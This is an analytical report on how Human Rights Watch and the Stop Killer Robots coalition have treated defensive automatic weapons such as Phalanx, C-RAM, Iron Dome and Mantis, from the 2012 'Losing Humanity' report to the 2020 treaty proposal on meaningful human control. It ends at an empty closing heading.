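# How Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch treat defensive autonomous systems

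## The two organisations and the defensive weapons at issue

Human Rights Watch is a non-governmental organisation that investigates human rights abuses around the world, and Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of such organisations. Both campaign for a treaty on weapons that choose and attack targets without human approval. Several armed forces already own guns and missile launchers that come close to that description and shoot down incoming rockets, shells and missiles within seconds of detecting them. This report examines what the two organisations say about these defensive weapons.

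Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch have not sought to ban defensive autonomous systems. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch classed these systems as automatic rather than fully autonomous and thought them less dangerous to civilians, but wanted them studied further. The later treaty model in Stop Killer Robots' *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* would prohibit weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and would regulate the rest, including most missile defences.

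### The organisations and how they are linked

Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity* on 19 November 2012. In its press release, Human Rights Watch called the 50-page report the first major publication on fully autonomous weapons by a non-governmental organisation. The two publishers wanted a treaty that would absolutely prohibit the development, production and use of such weapons. The weapons did not yet exist, and many experts then thought they were 20 to 30 years away. The report also covered missile defences, which already existed, as a step towards full autonomy.

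According to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*, the coalition formed in October 2012, a month before the report came out. It launched publicly in London in April 2013. Human Rights Watch's launch announcement, *New Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), lists the bans on antipersonnel landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers as earlier successes of several member groups. Those campaigns targeted whole classes of weapon, as did the new coalition's initial call for a "preemptive and comprehensive ban". The coalition now has more than 300 member organisations and academic partners in over 75 countries.

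Human Rights Watch co-founded the coalition, coordinated it from 2012 to 2021 and still sits on its steering committee, with Amnesty International, the British weapons-policy group Article 36 and nine others. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic also prepared the November 2019 text in which the coalition first set out the elements of a treaty.

One lawyer, Bonnie Docherty, was involved in much of this work. A biographical note in Docherty's *The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty* lists posts at both institutions in 2020, as lecturer and associate director at the Harvard clinic and as senior researcher in the Arms Division of Human Rights Watch. Docherty's *FAQ Treaty Elements* (2020) answered the hard questions about the proposal on the coalition's behalf. According to the International Human Rights Clinic's *Clinic, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Propose Elements of a New Treaty*,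 Docherty presented both papers on 2 April 2020 at an online forum that Germany had originally planned to hold in Berlin. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* page lists a January 2026 statement by Docherty to a consultation under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014.

The two organisations' agreement about missile defenses, at least in the papers up to 2021, is therefore closer to one opinion than to two independent ones. The coalition's later thinking also has other sources. Article 36 produced the leaflet that sets out the later treaty model, and Elizabeth Minor, the coalition's head of policy since August 2025, came from Article 36.

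### In, on and out of the loop

Arguments about these weapons usually concern how much a person is involved in each attack, and Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons into three groups on that basis. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. The armed drones that the United States flew over Afghanistan were in this group because a person made the final decision to fire. A human-on-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force by itself while an operator watches and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both without any human input or interaction.

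If the operator does nothing, a weapon with a person "in the loop" does not fire, whereas one with a person "on the loop" does. This difference may have little effect on the results when the operator has minutes to think, but it matters a great deal when there is only a second or so.

Human Rights Watch's proposed ban covered "fully autonomous weapons". The term included all out-of-the-loop weapons, and any on-the-loop weapon with so little human supervision that it was effectively out of the loop.

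At the 2013 launch, Steve Goose, who directed the organisation's Arms Division, put the demand more simply, saying that a human should always be "in-the-loop" for decisions on the battlefield. Taken literally, that rules out every on-the-loop weapon, including naval guns that had been in service for more than thirty years. The formal call for a ban never ruled out all on-the-loop weapons.

### How a point-defense system works

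A point-defense system protects a ship, a base or some other small area by destroying incoming missiles, rockets, shells or aircraft at short range. In 2012, Human Rights Watch used the term "automatic weapons defense system" for any system that senses an incoming munition and automatically responds to stop it. This second term fits Iron Dome better because Iron Dome defends whole towns.

The sequence is much the same in all of them. A radar searches the sky and detects a moving object. The system tracks the object, measuring its position repeatedly to work out its speed and direction. A computer then evaluates the track against criteria that people wrote in advance, to decide whether the object threatens what the system protects. If it does, the system aims at the point where the object will be when the rounds or the interceptor arrives, and fires. It then assesses the result and can fire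 again if the object is still coming. If not, it stops. Phalanx combines all these functions in one system, though separate systems usually perform them, according to *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists.

A person can approve the shot after the evaluation, or watch the sequence and stop it, but there is little time for either. An object moving at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers three kilometres in ten seconds, and the radar, the computer and the flight of the intercepting round take up part of that time. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that human involvement in these systems, where it existed at all, came down to accepting or overriding the computer's plan in a matter of seconds, and gave four examples.

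#### Phalanx

The MK 15 Phalanx is a radar-guided 20mm gun with six rotating barrels, and a warship's last defense against missiles that its other weapons have failed to stop. The US Navy first installed it in 1980, on the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea. Human Rights Watch gave its rate of fire as 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute. According to the US Navy's *MK 15* (2021), an official fact file, the gun fires at the higher rate against missiles and aircraft and at the lower rate against other threats, such as small fast boats. The magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 20 seconds of continuous fire at the higher rate.

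Of the four systems, Phalanx needs the least from its operators. The Navy describes it as the only deployed close-in weapon that can autonomously search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess the kill. Once the crew has activated it in this mode, it needs no further human command to fire. A sailor who is watching and able to stop it is on the loop, but if nobody is watching, the human is out of the loop. Besides munitions, its targets include aircraft, helicopters and boats, which may have people in them.

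Phalanx remains in use. *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Ziezulewicz, 2024) reports that the American destroyer used it in January 2024 to shoot down a missile fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. At 300 metres a second, a missile covers that distance in roughly six seconds. In 2026, Iranian missiles, drones and small boats attacked two more American destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz. Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Deploys Aegis Destroyers to Defeat Iranian Missile Drone Attacks* (2026) lists Phalanx among the ships' short-range defences, but does not credit it with any of the interceptions.

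#### C-RAM

The Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar System (C-RAM) is a land-based version of Phalanx. The United States first deployed it in 2005 at forward operating bases in Iraq. By the time of the 2012 report, 22 systems had reportedly made more than 100 successful intercepts and given troops more than 2,000 warnings. Since there were about twenty warnings for every intercept, much of the system's value may have come from alerting soldiers to take cover.

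The human operator's role in C-RAM is disputed. A US Army publication that Human Rights Watch quoted has a human operator certifying the target, which would put a person in the loop. Human Rights Watch observed that the certification would have to be almost instantaneous for the gun to hit anything in time. Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare whom the report also quoted, argued that people make most of the decisions beforehand, when they program the machine. During an attack, he said, the operator can only veto, and has half a second to do so, and few operators will trust their own judgment over the computer's. Human Rights Watch connected this with "automation bias", the tendency to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. If Singer is right, C-RAM is in practice an on-the-loop weapon, even though its written procedure puts a human in the loop.

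C-RAM now also defends against drones. In *Drones, rockets fired at US embassy in Baghdad, security sources say*, Nazeh and Rasheed (2026) reported an attack on the embassy on 17 March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran. A witness saw at least three drones approach. C-RAM shot down two, and the third struck inside the compound.

#### Iron Dome

Israel's Iron Dome launches guided missiles instead of firing a gun, and it covers a much larger area. Its radar identifies short-range rockets and 155mm artillery shells up to 70 kilometres away. In 2012 Human Rights Watch described it as carrying 20 Tamir interceptor missiles and cited a reported success rate of more than 80 percent.

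Iron Dome formally keeps a human in the loop, because it cannot launch an interceptor without an operator's command. A split second after detecting a threat, the system sends the operator a recommended response, and the operator must decide immediately whether to give the command to fire. Human Rights Watch still put Iron Dome in the same group as Phalanx, presumably because an operator with so little time has little to go on except the recommendation.

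Iron Dome has faced far more rocket fire since then. In May 2026 the chairman of Rafael, the state-owned company that makes the system, said that Hamas and Hezbollah had together fired some 40,000 rockets at Israel since October 2023. Reuters' *Iron Dome nearly 99% effective against incoming missiles* (2026) takes its headline figure from the same speech, so the figure is the manufacturer's own estimate. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Iron Dome Receives Additional Upgrade* (2026) describes tests of improvements for handling high rates and volumes of fire, and of joint operation with Iron Beam, a laser weapon now linked to Iron Dome's battle management centre.

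More rockets at once must leave an operator less time to consider each one. Israel has already automated much of a related decision, the choice of which defense system should engage a given missile. All Israel News' *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona* (2026) attributes that choice to the air defense array, working under a policy that the Air Force sets in advance, taking into account interceptor stocks and which batteries are active. This shows people moving from making individual decisions to setting the rules that govern thousands of them, though it does not establish who gives Iron Dome's command to fire.

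#### Mantis

Germany designed the NBS Mantis to protect its bases in Afghanistan. According to the 2012 report, it has six 35mm automatic guns firing 1,000 rounds a minute and can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away. A shell travelling at 300 metres a second would cover 1,350 metres in that time, nearly half the distance to the base. The guns fire airburst ammunition, made to destroy rockets, shells and mortar rounds before they arrive, according to Janes (2023).

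Human Rights Watch found a description of Mantis in which detection and engagement ran automatically, in a process that the operator "only has to monitor". Its sources did not make clear whether monitoring included the power to stop the guns. Mantis was an on-the-loop weapon if the operator had that power, and an out-of-the-loop weapon otherwise.

The German armed forces received two Mantis systems at the end of 2012 and in 2023 gave both to Slovakia, where their task is to protect critical infrastructure in the east. The Slovak Ministry of Defence's *MANTIS air defence systems to permanently strengthen the defence of Slovak skies* describes Mantis as a "fully automated weapon station" whose targets now include drones.

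#### Supervision in half a second

Human Rights Watch defined fully autonomous weapons to include on-the-loop weapons with very little human supervision. An operator has only half a second to veto a C-RAM gun's fire, so on that test alone C-RAM would be a candidate for the ban, and Phalanx and Mantis might be too. Human Rights Watch excluded all three by classing them as automatic rather than autonomous.

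## The first distinction: automatic defenses and fully autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch classed missile defenses as automatic, so its proposed ban needed no exception for them. It kept to this argument until at least 2016.

### The argument from definitions

Human Rights Watch took the distinction from Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, who also gave the 2012 report a technical review. Sharkey defines an automatic robot as one that runs through a "pre-programmed sequence of operations" or moves in a structured environment, such as a robot arm painting a car. An autonomous robot also follows a program, but it works in open, unstructured environments and uses sensor data to adjust its movements.

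The argument has four steps:

1. The treaty should ban fully autonomous weapons.
2. A machine that runs a pre-programmed sequence, or moves in a structured environment, is automatic and not autonomous.
3. Systems that detect and shoot down incoming munitions are machines of that kind.
4. The treaty should therefore not ban them.

Human Rights Watch was cautious about the third step. It granted that these systems had "a significant degree of autonomy" and wrote only that they "can better be classified as automatic". It also gave a practical reason for treating them differently. They seemed less dangerous to civilians because they stay in one place, defend rather than attack, and aim at munitions. A footnote cites Armin Krishnan, whose book *Killer Robots* classifies machines differently but reaches the same result. Krishnan described Phalanx as having "pre-programmed autonomy", meaning that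 it follows its designer's or user's instructions and can hardly depart from them.

Human Rights Watch said that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, so states could ban them preemptively. If Phalanx had counted as one, the US Navy would have owned such weapons since 1980, and the campaign would have been asking governments to give up guns that protected their own sailors. Human Rights Watch instead called the existing defenses "precursors". Its April 2015 report *Mind the Gap* still used that term and gave Iron Dome and Phalanx as examples, according to Common Dreams (2015).

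Sharkey's two definitions overlap. Phalanx tracks its target by radar and turns its gun to follow, so it adjusts its motors in response to its sensors, just as Sharkey's autonomous robot does. Only the environment can then distinguish the two kinds of system. A car factory is structured because its owner decides what is in it and where. Nobody has that control over the sky around a warship, where an enemy chooses what to send and when, and civilian aircraft may be passing.

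The sky can count as structured only in the looser sense that few kinds of object fly in it. A small object closing on the ship at several hundred metres a second is almost certainly a weapon. This reasoning works well for rockets and anti-ship missiles but less well for aircraft, which Phalanx can also engage.

### The Pentagon's "local defense" category

Two days after the 2012 report came out, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, the first policy on fully autonomous weapons that any country had announced. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published an assessment of the directive in April 2013. The Pentagon replaced the directive in 2023.

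The Pentagon sorted the weapons differently. Its "autonomous weapon systems" included what it called human-supervised weapons, whose operator can step in and stop an attack. Human Rights Watch calls these on-the-loop weapons. The directive permitted them for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that come too fast or in too great a number for people to deal with one at a time. It did not permit them to select humans as targets. Other autonomous weapons could use only nonlethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, and only against objects. Anything beyond these limits needed approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before development and again before fielding.

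In its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, Human Rights Watch likened the local defense category to its own category of automatic weapons defense systems, since both were for defensive use against materiel. It said more plainly than it had in 2012 that these defenses would not meet its definition of a fully autonomous weapon, so the ban would not cover them. Its reason was still Sharkey's, that automatic systems follow a set sequence or work in a structured environment, while fully autonomous weapons would operate more freely and so be harder to control. Stop Killer Robots posted Human Rights Watch's review (2013) on its website, so the coalition was circulating this position from the month of its public launch.

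This approach only partly resembles the Pentagon's policy. The Pentagon regarded these defenses as autonomous and allowed them on condition that somebody supervised them. Human Rights Watch regarded them as automatic, and Sharkey's definition of "automatic" doesn't mention an operator. The two approaches led to the same result for a Phalanx with an attentive crew, but the Pentagon's default rules were stricter about one firing with nobody at the console.

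At this stage, Human Rights Watch also did not think that aiming at objects was enough to make a weapon acceptable. In the same review, it warned that fully autonomous weapons confined to materiel targets could still harm civilians because encounters between robots are inherently unpredictable. Much of its 2013 argument therefore depended on the structured environment in which automatic defenses operate.

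### Debris, and the case of Iran Air Flight 655

Human Rights Watch had concerns about the exempt systems too, and wrote in 2012 that full autonomy would only magnify them. One was that C-RAM operators have half a second to veto an attack, and another was that automation bias makes them reluctant to do so. A third was that when an interceptor destroys a rocket over a populated area, the debris can kill or injure people below. The debris would fall even if a person had fired, so this is mainly an objection to shooting down rockets over populated areas. Automation adds to the problem in one respect, since an operator with half a second cannot weigh the likely damage from the debris against the likely damage from the rocket.

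The most serious case in the 2012 report is Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Human Rights Watch mentioned the case in two footnotes and wrote in both that Phalanx "was involved". It described Phalanx as part of Aegis, the ship's network of air-defense radar and computers.

Two SM-2 missiles, not Phalanx, destroyed the airliner, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The ship's captain made the decision to fire and turned the firing key. The missiles hit the aircraft at 13,500 feet, eight nautical miles from the ship and far beyond the range of Phalanx's 20mm gun.

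The airliner had taken off seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The crew picked up a brief transponder signal that they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, possibly from a military aircraft on the ground, and labelled the airliner an F-14. It did not answer their warnings. One sailor then called out repeatedly that it was descending towards the ship, although the consoles showed it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without checking his own console, and the captain had a minute or less to decide.

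The Navy had feared that the inquiry would discredit Aegis, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, but the blame fell on the crew. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs reviewed the inquiry and concluded that Aegis had performed as designed and that its data were accurate. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, so human operators had to make that judgment.

Human Rights Watch did mention the finding about stress on the crew, and concluded that, whatever the cause, the incident called for great care in using automatic defenses. The incident is poor evidence for that, because the crew's error was not automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine even when it is wrong. The machine was right, and the crew trusted one another instead. If anything, the incident counts against relying on a human decision to protect civilians when there are only seconds to make it.

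It is also evidence against calling the sky a structured environment. The investigation found that 18 commercial air routes crossed the Gulf area and covered at least half of its navigable waters. A weapon that engages aircraft there has to distinguish an airliner from a fighter, which neither Aegis nor the crew did. A weapon that engages only incoming missiles has a much easier task in the same sky, so whether an environment is structured depends partly on what the weapon is meant to engage.

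### Why the operator does not matter to the exemption

Human Rights Watch's two tests, supervision and Sharkey's definition, lead to opposite conclusions about C-RAM. Sharkey's definition excludes it. The 2012 recommendations extended the ban to weapons whose operator "may not have enough time to override a computer's decision" to fire, which would include C-RAM if its operator has only half a second.

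The two tests are compatible if a fully autonomous weapon is one that works in an unstructured environment and that nobody effectively supervises. C-RAM would then not count as fully autonomous, however little its operator does, because its environment is structured. Human Rights Watch never put the definition this way, but this reading probably makes the best sense of what it wrote. It means that the exemption depends on the setting and the target, so a C-RAM gun that fires by itself is as exempt as one that waits for a soldier's approval.

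Human Rights Watch's treatment of South Korea's sentry guns fits this reading. The guns are also stationary and defensive, but they can target people, and the organization did not class them with Phalanx.

Human Rights Watch acknowledged that determining the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable autonomy would need further study.

### The critics

Steven Groves of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, thought that fully autonomous weapons already existed. *The U.S. Should Oppose the U.N.’s Attempt to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (Groves, 2015) used the Pentagon's definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Phalanx arguably meets that definition, as does the Israeli Harpy, a flying weapon that searches for enemy radars and crashes into them. Groves wrote that the campaigners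 wanted to ban any weapon that could engage a target without a human command, even if it could comply with the law of war, and called this an "unworkable standard".

Groves was right that the Pentagon's definition included human-supervised weapons, as Human Rights Watch had itself noted in 2013. But the group's proposed ban used a different definition, and it had said two years before Groves wrote that local defenses fell outside it. His objection applies better to the campaign's slogans, such as Steve Goose's demand for a human always "in-the-loop", than to the formal proposal. Exempting weapons by definition still had a drawback, because the advocates used "autonomous" in a sense that the US military did not share, and a treaty would need both sides to agree on what the word meant.

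The lawyers Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, doubted that anyone could maintain a distinction between automatic and autonomous weapons. They described Phalanx, Iron Dome and the American Patriot missile system as highly automated weapons that some people would call autonomous. In their view, whether a supervised weapon is really operating by itself depends on its crew, their training and the conditions at the time. They argued that an outsider could not tell the two kinds apart and a military could easily turn one into the other, so states could evade a ban with little effort.

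Part of this objection does not apply to Human Rights Watch's exemption, which holds regardless of what the operator does. But the list of permitted targets is also set largely by programming, which an outsider cannot see either. The list can also grow. Newer models of Phalanx defend against helicopters and small gunboats as well as missiles.

Anderson and colleagues also argued from the law of war, which forbids a weapon as such only if it is indiscriminate by nature, causes unnecessary suffering or has effects that nobody can control. For other weapons, the law governs how armed forces use them. They gave the example of defending ships against missiles, where civilians are unlikely to be present and even a fully autonomous weapon could therefore comply. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt (2013) had already criticised the 2012 report for blurring the distinction between weapons that are illegal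 in themselves and lawful weapons used unlawfully.

### The replies of 2016

In *Making the Case* (2016), Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic answered 16 such objections. They rejected regulation and insisted on an absolute ban, so whether a weapon would be banned still depended on whether it met the definition of a fully autonomous weapon.

Contention 2 is the critics' argument that fully autonomous weapons have lawful uses and could be confined to safe tasks, including intercepting rockets, attacking isolated targets in deserts and operating under the sea. Human Rights Watch replied that a defender can imagine some lawful use for almost any condemned weapon. Supporters of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over a wide area, used to say that armies could lawfully fire them at a military target in an empty desert. Armies then used them in populated areas, in Iraq in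 2003 and in Lebanon in 2006. Human Rights Watch argued that once armies have stockpiled weapons, they rarely keep to such limits.

This argument is not relevant as a reply to Schmitt, because he was describing existing law and Human Rights Watch was asking for new law. It is somewhat persuasive as an argument for new law, since states banned cluster munitions even though those weapons had lawful uses.

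The analogy is weaker for missile defense. A cluster bomb works the same way over a desert and over a town, so switching from one use to the other takes only an order. A gun built to hit incoming shells is harder to turn on a town, and by 2016 Phalanx had been in service for 36 years without becoming an offensive weapon. Its use had still expanded from ships to land bases and from shooting at missiles to shooting at boats, which is some evidence of the spread that Human Rights Watch feared. Human Rights Watch exempts Phalanx, but if stockpiled weapons tend to be put to wider uses, it should worry about automatic defenses too.

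In Contention 8, on military advantage, Human Rights Watch argued that where speed matters, as in missile defense, automatic systems could stop threats as effectively as fully autonomous weapons and more predictably. If so, a ban would not weaken missile defense. The claim about effectiveness is plausible for unguided rockets and shells, whose paths a computer can calculate soon after launch. It is less obviously true of missiles that manoeuvre or release decoys, against which an adaptive defense might do better than a fixed routine. Human Rights Watch offered no test or comparison, and could hardly have done so, since by its own account fully autonomous weapons did not exist.

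In the same passage, Human Rights Watch described automation and autonomy as "different ends of the same spectrum", with automatic weapons working in a "more structured" environment. This is more accurate than the 2012 report's division of robots into two separate kinds, but it weakens the exemption because a spectrum has no natural boundary. Human Rights Watch still needed to specify how structured an environment must be for a weapon to be exempt, but it did not do so.

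Taken literally, Human Rights Watch's standard for human control in Contention 12 also rules out the systems it recommended in Contention 8. The standard requires human control over each individual attack. Human Rights Watch rejected some critics' view that control during design and deployment is sufficient. Yet people exercise most of their control over a Phalanx in its automatic mode at those stages, and the same is true of C-RAM if Singer is right.

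Human Rights Watch considered automatic defenses predictable, and its main objection to control at the design stage was that complex weapons would behave unpredictably. This gave it one possible reply, but in making it, the group would concede that control in advance can be enough when a weapon is predictable. It would then need another reason to ban an equally predictable weapon aimed at people.

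## The later distinction: prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest

In November 2019 Stop Killer Robots gave such a reason when it proposed a treaty that would ban any weapon that selects people as targets, even a predictable one under human control. It argued that killing people based on sensor data violates their dignity. The treaty would also set conditions on the use of missile defenses, which Human Rights Watch had excluded from its ban by definition.

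### What the treaty would cover

The proposal covers every weapon that applies force to a target based on sensor data. Stop Killer Robots explains on its policy page that once a person has activated such a weapon, it can attack for a period without further human approval. That person does not choose the specific object it hits, or the exact time and place. The coalition calls all of these weapons "autonomous weapons", and sometimes uses "fully autonomous weapons" for those that nobody can meaningfully control. The treaty's coverage no longer depends on Sharkey's distinction between automatic and autonomous machines, so a gun that runs a fixed program is covered if its sensors trigger the shot.

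Most covered weapons would remain legal. Docherty, in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, the coalition's FAQ of February 2020, explained that the scope was broad so that states would have to assess every such system and no dangerous type would escape regulation. The treaty's obligations have three parts:

- a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force;
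- prohibitions on developing, producing or using weapons that by their nature operate without such control, and weapons that select people as targets;
- positive obligations, meaning rules on design and use that keep all other autonomous weapons under meaningful human control.

The general obligation concerns conduct rather than particular machines, so it would apply to technology the drafters had not foreseen. It would apply to police forces as well as armies.

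The coalition's examples of weapons that nobody can meaningfully control include those whose area or duration of operation the user cannot limit, and those that could change their own type of target during an operation. Docherty added weapons that are too complex for their users to understand, such as those that apply force based on machine learning. This last example matters for missile defense because the prohibition has no exception for defensive weapons. A future naval gun that used machine learning to decide which radar tracks to shoot at could be illegal even if it only ever fired at missiles. Navies would then have to rely on simpler automatic systems, which Human Rights Watch had argued in 2016 would defend just as well.

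### The components of control

Docherty grouped what would count as meaningful control under three headings, and wrote that merely switching a weapon on would not count.

Under the decision-making components, operators should understand who and what is in the area and what the weapon could attack, and they should have enough time to judge whether an attack is lawful. Under the technological components, the weapon should behave predictably and reliably, give the operator relevant information, and allow a person to intervene after activation, for example to abort an attack if civilians arrive. The operational components limit when and where the weapon can operate and what it can target.

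Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* in October 2020 in support of the proposal. They wrote that no single component is enough to make control meaningful, but did not specify how far strength in one can make up for weakness in another. That is the main question for point defense. A C-RAM operator with half a second to veto a shot has no time to deliberate, but the gun protects a small area and fires at a narrow range of targets.

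Docherty's explanation of the operational limits suggests an answer. The limits reduce the chance that what the operator knew when activating the weapon will be out of date when it fires. An officer who puts a Phalanx into automatic mode for ten minutes during a missile attack, with no civilian aircraft nearby, knows nearly everything that matters about what the gun will shoot at. If the gun stays in that mode for a week, the officer knows much less.

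The later position allows control that people exercise in advance, which Human Rights Watch had rejected as insufficient in 2016. It fits missile defense better, but it concedes something to the critics.

### Why weapons that target people are different

A target profile is the pattern of sensor data that triggers a weapon. Phalanx responds to radar tracks with certain speeds and directions. A weapon aimed at people would need a profile that represents a person through indicators such as weight, heat, movement or biometric features.

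The *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021) sets out Stop Killer Robots' case against such weapons. Its main objection, a moral one, is that these weapons turn people into data for a machine to sort and let software determine who lives and who dies. The coalition also raised practical objections. A weapon programmed to attack only certain people would have to distinguish lawful targets from protected people, which under the law of war depends on the context of each case. Its target profile might also select people by race, gender or age. A weapon programmed to attack everyone in an area would not have to distinguish between people, but it could easily be indiscriminate. The coalition thought an army's promise to keep civilians out of the area would be unreliable in practice, and objected that relying on it would shift the burden of avoiding harm onto civilians.

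The practical objections hardly apply to shooting down munitions, because a mortar shell is never a civilian and cannot surrender. The people point defense endangers are mostly bystanders, such as passengers on an airliner that a crew mistakes for a threat. The treaty would protect them through its rules on control.

The moral objection is harder to assess. It does not depend on the weapon making mistakes, so better sensors would not resolve it. But someone who cares only about how many people die and whether the attack was lawful has little reason to accept it. The coalition could still defend the ban to that person on practical grounds, although this defense would be weaker where there are no civilians.

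Treating people and objects differently has precedents. The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits mines that a person's presence or contact sets off, but permits mines that a soldier detonates by remote control. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons is the closer precedent for missile defense. *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* points out that armed forces still use lasers against materiel.

The ban depends on what the target profile represents, so a weapon that targets vehicles would not automatically be illegal, even if people were inside them.

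### Iron Dome and Phalanx under the proposal

In answer to question 3 of the 2020 FAQ, Docherty said the treaty would extend to existing weapons that relied on sensor processing to select and engage targets, such as Iron Dome and Phalanx. But Docherty added that the final treaty "would be unlikely to restrict their use" because these systems operate within tight parameters, in relatively controlled environments, and against munitions rather than people, and because a human has an opportunity to override them.

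In the 2012 argument, a controlled environment helped determine whether the ban applied to a weapon at all, but here it is evidence that a weapon already covered by the treaty is under control. This use is better because environments can be controlled to different degrees, and a treaty can set different conditions for each. For example, states could allow automatic fire in the open ocean but require a person to approve each shot near a civilian air route.

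The override is the least convincing reason, because Human Rights Watch itself warned in 2012 about hurried vetoes and automation bias. Docherty did not explain why an override should now count in these weapons' favor. The point about munitions is true of Iron Dome but only partly true of Phalanx, which can also engage aircraft and boats.

It is also unclear whether Iron Dome belongs in the treaty. The coalition's definition covers only weapons that attack without further human approval, so Iron Dome does not meet it if the system cannot launch an interceptor without an operator's command. On its *Frequently asked questions* web page, Stop Killer Robots calls weapons whose operator must approve any attack "approval based systems" and separates them from autonomous weapons. Docherty may have included Iron Dome because its operator has so little time to approve a launch. If so, states would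 need to decide how quick an approval can be before it stops counting as one.

Docherty said only that these defenses "seem" to be under meaningful human control, and left the decision to the states negotiating the treaty. Docherty also suggested that assessing existing systems could help states work out what meaningful human control is. This is a little circular, because Phalanx will meet any standard that states base on it.

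Even so, the 2020 proposal differs substantially from Human Rights Watch's proposed ban in 2013, which would have placed no conditions on a navy's use of Phalanx. Under the 2020 proposal, the crew might have to understand how the gun works before activating it, and the gun might have to meet minimum standards of predictability and reliability. The treaty could also limit where and for how long the gun operated, so it might be unlawful for a crew to leave a Phalanx in automatic mode for weeks beside a busy air route, even if another ship could use an identical gun lawfully.

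### The Pentagon's exception and the 2025 report

Human Rights Watch came closest to endorsing a specific exception for point defense in 2023, after the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons. The revised directive still normally requires senior officials to review and approve autonomous weapons, but it waives that review for systems that "select and engage materiel targets" in local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks. Human Rights Watch wrote that such an exception "may be legitimate".

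It made this remark while criticizing the Pentagon for distinguishing between people and objects mainly by loosening the rules for objects. The directive still allowed autonomous weapons to target people after a senior review, which officials could waive in cases of urgent military need.

Human Rights Watch called the exempt systems semi-autonomous. This is probably a mistake, because the 2012 directive classed local defenses as autonomous and the new directive kept its definition of the term. If the label were right, Human Rights Watch would have conceded very little, because a person chooses the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon.

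The concession is modest. A weapon not reviewed by senior officials could still be subject to rules on human control, and Human Rights Watch recommended that the United States adopt all the elements of the proposed treaty as national policy. It also welcomed the directive's new requirement that designers confine a weapon's engagements to a geographic area, which is one of the operational components of control.

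Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) again describes Iron Dome and Phalanx as existing systems that have some autonomy but are limited in their targets, duration, area and environment. This time it does not mention an override. It also groups them with loitering munitions, which stay in the air searching for a target before they attack. Since loitering munitions are attack weapons, the 2025 distinction depends on how narrowly a weapon operates, not on whether it is defensive.

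### Is regulation weaker than a ban?

Human Rights Watch had argued against regulation three years before the coalition proposed it. In Contention 11 of *Making the Case*, Human Rights Watch replied to critics who wanted to permit fully autonomous weapons in certain places or for certain purposes. It repeated that armies would be tempted to break such limits, and added that repressive governments might acquire the weapons and override any restrictive programming. It also argued that regulation would be harder to enforce than a ban, because any use violates a ban, while regulation requires someone to determine in each case whether the user followed the rules.

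In the 2020 FAQ, Docherty answered the charge of inconsistency by arguing that the positive obligations would not create exceptions to the prohibitions. The obligations would apply to different weapons, which are acceptable by design but could be used without meaningful control. Stop Killer Robots makes a related point on its website, describing a mixture of prohibitions and regulations as "broader in scope than a ban".

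In 2016 the choice was between banning fully autonomous weapons and regulating them. The later proposal still bans them, and it also regulates weapons that the earlier ban would have left without any rules, including Phalanx.

The reply works less well for weapons near the boundary. In 2012 Human Rights Watch wanted to ban weapons whose operators had too little time to override them. The later treaty would regulate some of these instead of banning them, if their design allows for control in other ways. The enforcement argument also applies to every regulated weapon. Whether a ship's crew used Phalanx lawfully could depend on its settings, how long it was on and what the crew knew about nearby air traffic. The navy would hold most of that information. Docherty proposed reporting requirements and "rigorous verification measures", but did not explain how inspectors would check the settings of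 a warship's guns.

Stop Killer Robots does not always apply its broad definition. On the same web page, written after November 2023, it says there are no verified reports yet of anyone using weapons that choose a target, and when and where to attack it, without human approval, although a Phalanx in automatic mode attacks without that approval. It calls the systems that states are deploying "precursor systems", much as Human Rights Watch described Phalanx in 2012.

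The statement is easier to defend if the coalition meant only the weapons it wants to prohibit. In 2021 it made the narrower claim that sensor-based weapons that target people without a human decision were not widely used. By August 2026 the website was out of date. Stop Killer Robots wrote in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing for governments, that armed forces were now deploying autonomous weapons on the battlefield, for example in Ukraine.

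### The negotiations in 2026

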